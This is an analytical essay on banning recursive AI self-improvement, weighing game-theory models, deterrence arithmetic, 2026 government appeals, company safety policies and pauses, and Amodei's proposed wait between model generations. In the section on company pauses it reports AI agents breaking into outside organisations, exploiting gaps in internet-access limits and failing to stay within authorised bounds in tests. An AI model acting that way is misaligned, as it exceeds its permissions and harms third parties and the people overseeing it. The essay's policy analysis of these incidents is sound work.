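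Let the benefit be 4 and the damage from each process be 3, which are Conitzer's numbers multiplied by four to avoid fractions. If both players race, each gets 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −2, −2 | 1, −3 |
| A holds back | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by 1 if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both race and get −2, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

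A promise to hold back has no effect here, because B gains 1 by racing even if it believes A's promise, and A knows this.

Now suppose the damage is 6 and a second process adds nothing to it. This would be true if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −2, −2 | −2, −6 |
| A holds back | −6, −2 | 0, 0 |

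A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A gets −2 by racing whatever B does, so holding back is the better choice if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

In this game a public promise can be enough, because neither player gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. A player who secretly intends to race also gains nothing by lying, since racing yields −2 whatever the other does.

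Promises become less reliable as the number of developers grows, though. Suppose there are five developers, one racer is enough to cause the full damage, and each developer will hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that all the others will too. If each thinks every other developer is 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four others do is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so all five would race even though none of them wants to. If a law raised the 90% to 95%, the chance would be 81% and they would all hold back. A shared ban can therefore be useful even among developers who don't want to cheat.

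Conitzer uses an analogy to explain how anyone could end up in the bad outcome. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable, and both like candles. If one lights candles, the other may as well too, because this won't change whether the house burns. They have always lit small candles without a fire. Now the shops sell only very large ones, and each neighbour still expects the other to light them. Conitzer suspects that AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious methods, and so expect everyone to push ahead with self-improvement too.

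### Which game the developers are playing

Some people at the October event where Conitzer's working group met objected to calling the race a Prisoner's Dilemma. His analysis partly supports them, because the game changes with the size of the risk and with how much a second process adds to it. He thinks a second process probably adds some risk, but less than the first. If it does half as much extra damage as the first, the same method gives four cases.

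| Damage from one process, compared with its benefit to the developer | What each player prefers | What would stop the race |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2/3 | To race, and both gain | Only a ban imposed on unwilling players |
| 2/3 to 1 | To race whatever the other does, though both lose | An enforced ban |
| 1 to 2 | To hold back if the other does | A credible promise |
| More than 2 | To hold back whatever the other does | Nothing more is needed |

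The more dangerous self-improvement is, the easier it should be to stop people from pursuing it, but only if they agree about the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about self-improvement for months and also believes that companies can build AI safely. A developer who thinks the damage is half the benefit will race whatever its rivals promise, and a rival who thinks the damage is one and a half times the benefit will then race too. Because one optimistic developer can cause a voluntary agreement to fail, there is good reason to want an enforced ban even if most developers are in the third row.

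The payoffs also count only the two developers. If self-improvement goes badly, most of the people harmed will not be owners of AI companies. In the first row, both developers profit while the public may bear a far larger loss, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on showing that developers face a dilemma.

Some developers may find the benefit very large. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of telling prospective investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". The accusation comes from an opponent, since the institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence. But a company that raises money on such a claim has a reason to race even if it no longer fears its rivals.

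Conitzer's model is deliberately simple. The players are equal, know the risk, and choose once, simultaneously. Real developers move towards self-improvement in small steps and can see some of what their rivals do. He also doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to quantify them. He points out that defining a clear red line could turn the gradual process into a sharp decision.

### When a ban holds

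In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a ban has to make cheating unprofitable. If p is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating, a player who cares only about expected results complies when

p × F > G.

In the first payoff table, the gain from cheating, G, is 1 whether or not the other player cheats. With a 25% chance of detection, any penalty above 4 outweighs that gain on average. Each player then does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

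Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from secretly letting its AI build a successor. The penalty needed to deter it depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it and whether getting caught also stops the project. If the company loses its gain when caught, the condition for deterrence is p × F > (1 − p) × G, where p is the probability of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the $10 billion gain.

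| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps its gain | Penalty needed if detection stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than $100 billion | More than $90 billion |
| 50% | More than $20 billion | More than $10 billion |
| 90% | More than $11 billion | More than $1.1 billion |

Long projects are easier to deter. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing the project in any given month, their chance of noticing it within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. A penalty of $14 billion would then be enough to deter the company even if it kept its gain.

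A fine of any size may fail to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins, because the company can't lose more than it has. That is an argument for the prison terms in the American bills, which would apply to the people who make the decision. A more serious problem is that it may be impossible to punish a cheater that has already built superintelligence, so only the chance of detection before then counts as a deterrent.

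Countries have no court above them, and the most likely penalty for cheating is that the others start racing again. With the numbers from the first table, a country that cheats for a year before anyone notices gains 1 in that year and loses 2 in each year after that. The threat of a renewed race therefore deters any government that cares much about the second year, even without fines. But it works only if the first year of cheating doesn't settle the outcome. A ban between countries therefore has to start well before the dangerous step, as Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to do, so that the others still have time to respond when they catch a cheater.

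### Why "none" may be easier to agree on than a number

The parties have to agree where a limit lies before anyone can enforce it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither is an especially good choice, but each person picked what they thought the other would expect them to pick. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point.

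He used the same idea to explain why armies didn't use poison gas on the battlefield in Europe in the Second World War. To allow some gas, both sides would have needed the same understanding of how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" raised none of these questions. Some partial limit might have suited both sides better, but neither could guess which one the other had in mind.

Companies would disagree about where to set a cap on AI research automation. A cap of 30% would barely affect Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of the work in August. A company at 10% could triple its use of AI, while one at 40% would have to cut back. Each would argue for a number just above its own. If negotiators raised the cap from 30% to 35% to satisfy one company, they would have no principled reason to refuse 40% to the next. They would also have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work.

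"None" avoids that bargaining. It also makes violations easier to recognise, which raises the chance of detection in the deterrence condition.

The comparison with gas favours some bans over others, however. "No gas" described what the armies were already doing. A ban on all AI help with AI research, as in ControlAI's plan, would require every frontier developer to give up its normal way of working. "No fully autonomous self-improvement", as in Bengio's proposal, matches what the companies say they do now, so it is the more natural focal point. But a developer might satisfy that rule by adding a single trivial human step, a loophole the ban on gas did not have.

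Numbers can be focal points too, especially round ones. A threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to agree on than one of 1.7 × 10^25, and a 90-day wait is easier to agree on than one of 83 days. By Schelling's argument, then, "none" has an advantage over a percentage but little over a simple waiting period. A focal point also only marks the line. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party still gains by crossing it, and fear of retaliation also restrained the armies of the Second World War.

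### A race with a single winner

In Conitzer's model, A can't stop B from building self-improving AI by building it first. Many people in the industry think otherwise, and the best-known model of their view is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the most progress wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

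A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by D. If both choose the same safety level s, which is the chance of avoiding disaster, the leader wins and the team behind has an expected payoff of (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team behind could overtake by cutting its safety by slightly more than D, for an expected payoff of about s − D. The leader is secure only if overtaking wouldn't increase the other team's payoff, which sets safety at D/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance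 of disaster falls to 40%.

More teams can make the race more dangerous. If skills range from 0 to 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows how skilled anyone is, two teams take full precautions but four take only half, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

The most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' skills can raise the risk of disaster. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills between 0 and 3, both take full precautions if neither knows any team's skill. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 15%. If each knows both, it is about 30%, because teams that find they are close in skill cut their precautions to stay ahead.

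Compulsory reporting could therefore do harm if the figures are published, because a company might learn that its rival is only weeks behind. Officials still need to know how fast AI research is accelerating. An inspector could reduce the danger by reporting publicly that a company has complied and keeping the details of its newest model confidential.

The model doesn't let teams stay out of the race or sign a treaty, so it can't show that a ban would work. It also assumes that safety always slows teams down, although a company whose agents keep breaking their own experiments might work faster with better-behaved ones. It does show that even teams who understand the danger perfectly may accept a high chance of disaster. A ban would remove the reward for taking that risk, while having fewer teams or less hostility between them would reduce it.

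### What governments and campaigners asked for in 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a joint appeal by national leaders, published on September 21, 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly. It carried 22 names, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa and three foreign ministers. Three days later, campaigners counted more than 27 heads of state and government among its supporters.

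The leaders wanted companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI systems cross certain ability thresholds. The appeal doesn't ask for a ban or mention self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it doesn't explicitly suggest a slowdown either. Testing before deployment would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

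*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The countries that did promise restraint were mostly not in the race.

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a civil-society response dated September 24, urges governments to limit self-improvement specifically "until it can be done safely" by establishing a common threshold that an independent party verifies. It objects that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It also calls for an authority with power over internal use of AI as well as public releases. The statement asks for a graduated limit but leaves the threshold to negotiation, which would raise the problem with percentages.

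The Future of Life Institute signed that statement and published its own response to the leaders, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). The response argued that countries should press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. It also called on governments to invest in technology for verifying how computer chips are used, so that the United States and China could one day make a deal. By November the institute had gone further, with its president, Anthony Aguirre, asking Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement at once and to support binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. This is close to a ban, and the Prisoner's Dilemma would require such laws on competitors.

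American supporters of a ban are more direct. Khanna said in September that "we need to stop, ban self-improving AI" (quoted in The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

The two leading countries, the United States and China, have so far agreed to talk. In late September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would include a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Nothing in his reported remarks amounts to a ban or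 a common threshold for self-improvement.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, they did agree on one prohibition. Bessent said they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This fits Schelling's theory, since they reportedly settled on "none" rather than a permitted degree of autonomy. But it is slight evidence because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put the agreement in a written statement, and it has no known means of enforcement.

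Talks and warning channels are most useful in a Stag Hunt, where each side mainly needs confidence in the other. They would do much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same is true of the public agreement among American companies. In September the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

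### If China doesn't stop

The main objection to a ban is that it would hand the lead to whichever country ignored it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei instead supports speed limits on self-improvement. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules in general, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

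Supporters of a treaty accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They also concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. They answer that a ban has to bind everyone, and that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most other countries with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. The objection is therefore strong against a permanent American ban but much weaker against a treaty, provided that China would join and comply.

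Whether racing is wise when China won't join a ban depends on how great the danger is. In the Stag Hunt, a country whose rival is certain to race gets −2 by racing and −6 by holding back, so racing is the better choice, as Amodei concludes. But if the damage from one process is more than twice the benefit of racing, and a second process adds half as much damage again, the country does better by holding back even when its rival races. People who expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control see little value in building it first.

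It is also uncertain whether China would race regardless. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Such remarks don't commit China to anything, so American officials are right not to rely on them. But a Chinese official who reads Trump's comments on regulation has just as much reason to doubt that Washington would hold back.

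A country with a lead can also slow down somewhat without any agreement and still stay ahead. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres, so that American companies have time to be more careful. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. If China doesn't wait, a 90-day delay per generation uses up a six-month lead in two generations. The lead would last longer if the controls slowed China down, or if Chinese companies depended on copying American models.

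Export controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If controls increased the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.75, safety would fall to about 0.53. Nobody has measured either quantity, so this shows only that controls could raise or lower safety.

Congress could avoid some of the risk by passing a ban that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. American companies would lose nothing if China refused, and China would know in advance what it would get in return for agreeing. But the race would continue until then, and each government would still need a way to check that the other was enforcing its ban.

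## How companies have kept and changed their own limits

A company might misjudge whether to let its AI systems build their successors even if it had no rivals. Supporters of a ban argue that people who stand to gain from continuing will always judge the next step safe, so the law should take the decision away from them.

Even a small bias matters when a company makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Suppose it has to rule on ten steps that are in fact dangerous, and a fair-minded reviewer wrongly approves 5% of such steps. The chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the wish to continue raises her error rate to 10%, the chance is about 65%. Since the risk is high even with a fair-minded reviewer, the case for removing discretion doesn't rest on bias alone. But bias is an important part of the argument for a ban, and the companies' own conduct offers some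 evidence about it.

### Motivated reasoning and the Challenger launch

The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed experiments on motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In one of them, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article didn't describe as at risk, consumption made no such difference. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would seem reasonable to an outsider, and that they don't notice how their wish directs their search for evidence.

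Motivated reasoning should therefore do the most harm where the evidence allows several readings. When a number is as uncertain as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, an executive who wants to continue can justify doing so without lying, by preferring one respectable method to another.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a gradual process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how engineers had dealt with damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage, but when some appeared on early flights, the engineers analysed it, found a margin of safety and recommended flying again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and they later accepted worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.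 She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule, because they had mostly followed their procedures.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. A NASA manager objected that they were inventing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA had already set a minimum air temperature of 31°F for a launch, and the air that morning was 36°F. Supporters of a ban can fairly take the dispute as a reason to settle a limit long before anyone wants to cross it, but this launch complied with a limit that NASA had settled in advance.

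### Promises that companies loosened

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. It committed to pausing if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place, and other companies soon published similar policies. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the idea, argued that a good policy should state specific conditions for a pause, not just a vague promise to improve safety later. It also argued that a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk much further if the world were united behind it.

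Anthropic's 2023 safety policy ranked safeguards by level. The company promised that by the time it reached the third level, it would define the fourth, including tests to give early warning that a model was approaching it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had set only general thresholds for the fourth level and had not defined the warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF rather than in its main list of revisions.

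Anthropic made a much bigger change in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

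The condition about a lead suggests that the company may have given up the pledge because it saw that its rivals weren't keeping a similar one. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma might do that even with perfectly balanced judgement. Bias could also explain the decision, since the pledge was becoming expensive to keep. The first explanation is a good reason for a shared ban, but it repeats the coordination argument, and the episode can't count in full as evidence for both that argument and the one about bias.

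The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

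The same version comes close to a self-imposed ban on runaway self-improvement. A model is "Critical" in this area if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains for several months a pace at which a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (four weeks, for example). At that level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nobody knows how firmly it would keep this promise, because GPT-6.2 Astra has reached only the level below.

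The framework has the same provision for cybersecurity, which offers a preview of how it might work for AI self-improvement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on September 1. Two days later, it began releasing the model with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI had spent part of August tightening its controls, and they may well have been sufficient, but the company that judged them sufficient also wanted to release the model.

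### Who measures the acceleration

A limit also depends on who measures whether a company has reached it. Anthropic had a version of Claude rate how much of the company's research Claude leads, and people then checked the results, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. The resulting figure of 26% may still be accurate, and it's hard to tell whether Anthropic would currently prefer a high or low one, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one reassures the public. But if a law capped the share of research that AI could lead at 30%, the company would have an obvious interest in a low figure.

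Anthropic already has to make one such judgement about itself, because its scaling policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". As Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* noted, the company disclosed in a filing before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the definition. A few days later, METR published its report on Anthropic. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought the company had probably crossed the threshold already. The two assessments may differ by only a few weeks of progress, and the data are imprecise enough to support either, but under the policy Anthropic's own assessment determines whether the threshold has been met.

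### The pauses

Companies have also delayed releases despite commercial pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the launch, although he was about to close a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were preparing their own releases. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

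In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and because early results suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, as EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* explains. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, attack its own systems to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

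OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the slowdown but kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The company wouldn't tell The Guardian when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*.

The September pause was broader and followed more incidents. An agent training on search tasks exploited a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which leaked users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It gave no date for resuming, saying only that it would do so once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the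 decision to OpenAI alone. Two months later, The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports, its leaders wrote that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

Late that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Seven weeks after that report, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. No law required OpenAI to get anyone outside the company to agree that the newer model had overcome the problem.

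Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In its latest delay, Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the meantime, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

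A critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. According to the same article, the company had already disclosed the six-week postponement in its prospectus in late October, describing it as a step to protect the model's weights from theft. The disclosure supports Anthropic's account more than the critic's, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus faces legal penalties. But it doesn't show how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

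These pauses show that companies do sometimes stop, but they still fit the subtler version of the claim rather well. Most followed events that were hard to interpret in a reassuring way, and under Kunda's theory people can accept an unwelcome conclusion in that situation. A ban is meant to help with a danger that gives no such warning, and the November delay is the only recent case of that kind. In every case, the company itself chose what to fix, judged whether it had fixed it, and decided when to start again.

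### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei had already said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. On November 30, 2026, he proposed that Congress make some of these decisions instead.

The central measure is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build another.

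The proposal has four other parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do.
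- Companies could not pass certain ability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal one could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Under its own rule, Anthropic waits only 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier do research aimed at making future models more capable. The model may do safety and security work in the meantime. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic is free to drop the wait.

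The table shows how many generations of models a company could complete in a year if each generation depended entirely on the one before and no useful work happened during the wait.

| Time to develop a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The wait has a stronger effect as the loop speeds up, and nobody has to prove that it is speeding up. A 14-day wait is too short to restrain a very fast developer, who could still produce 19 generations a year. People and older models would keep working during the wait, so the actual number would be somewhat higher.

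The exemption for safety work leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as safety, but an inspector could at least watch for abuse. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic recently used about 6% of its research computing power on safety tasks. If that share jumped to 40% in the two weeks after each new model, the inspector would have reason to ask what the model was really doing.

Amodei argues against stopping altogether because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that safe development was impossible.

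His third reason is the weakest. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it, or how he would find out if it were false. The promise to stop relies on the same judgement that the motivated-reasoning argument gives reason to doubt. Amodei would have to notice that his company, which has just raised $81.3 billion from investors, could no longer build AI safely. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

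Amodei's position is closer to that of some supporters of a ban than his reasons suggest. He calls fully autonomous self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's article. Bengio would forbid much the same thing, while Amodei would use delays and thresholds to keep companies from reaching it.

Amodei has also moved towards stricter regulation. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block the release of dangerous models. He thought the most powerful systems might one day need to be treated more strictly, as nuclear material for weapons is, but he didn't want lawmakers to get ahead of the evidence. Five months later he wanted the government to be able to block training too.

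Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for OpenAI. They would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and relax the limit as confidence in safety techniques grows. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. 凤凰网 notes that the proposal doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

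### Too little or too much

Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short. He said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", in remarks Common Dreams quoted from TechCrunch. The table supports him on the wait. If a company cut the time it takes to develop a model from 180 days to 30, it could go from two generations a year to four, even with a 60-day wait. The ability thresholds might prevent this, depending on where lawmakers set them.

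Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect case-by-case regulation to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the testing and blocking powers, and equally to any ban that an agency can lift project by project. It doesn't apply to the wait itself, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous.

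Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophe. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, told critics of the company's leaked draft bill that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He also promised to revise the section on state laws, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

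Other critics think the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though it didn't explain how that protection would work. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attacked an earlier plan for approving models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted delays, capture by the big companies and a Chinese victory, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

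The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation of this kind would protect Anthropic from newcomers who can't afford to comply. The complaint has some force against audits and testing, which cost money, though companies far from the frontier would be exempt. It has much less force against the wait. If the law followed Anthropic's own version, only a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait, so the burden would fall on whoever was ahead and its rivals would have time to catch up. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up most of a lead. Some critics therefore make the opposite accusation, that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants the leader to stop for it, though both complaints can't be right at the same time.

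An OpenAI employee, writing in Hyperdimensional and giving only his own views, objects to broad bans for a different reason. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps produce more of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and carries out the development of its successor. Weak recursion is old: iron tools helped people make more iron, and AI has long helped people make better AI. He opposes banning it, partly because every frontier developer relies on AI for its safety work. But he would support laws against handing control of AI development to AI, and he wants them to apply worldwide. Amodei's critics who oppose broad bans may therefore accept a narrow ban on fully autonomous AI development.

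### Whether the record proves bias

Some observers doubt that the companies' calls for restraint are sincere. When Anthropic asked in June for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* says that any market leader would like its competitors to stop, but that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. Who is right hardly matters to the motivated-reasoning argument, because people can be sincere and still be biased by their interests, as the women in the caffeine experiment presumably were.

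A changed promise is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased company would also revise promises it made when it knew less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biased company has an 80% chance of loosening a given promise and an unbiased one 50%. Someone who began with even odds would be about 62% confident of bias after one loosened promise and 72% after two. If a biased company is half as likely as an unbiased one to delay a model when nothing has gone wrong, Anthropic's November delay lowers that confidence to 56%. Other plausible numbers also leave a good deal of doubt.

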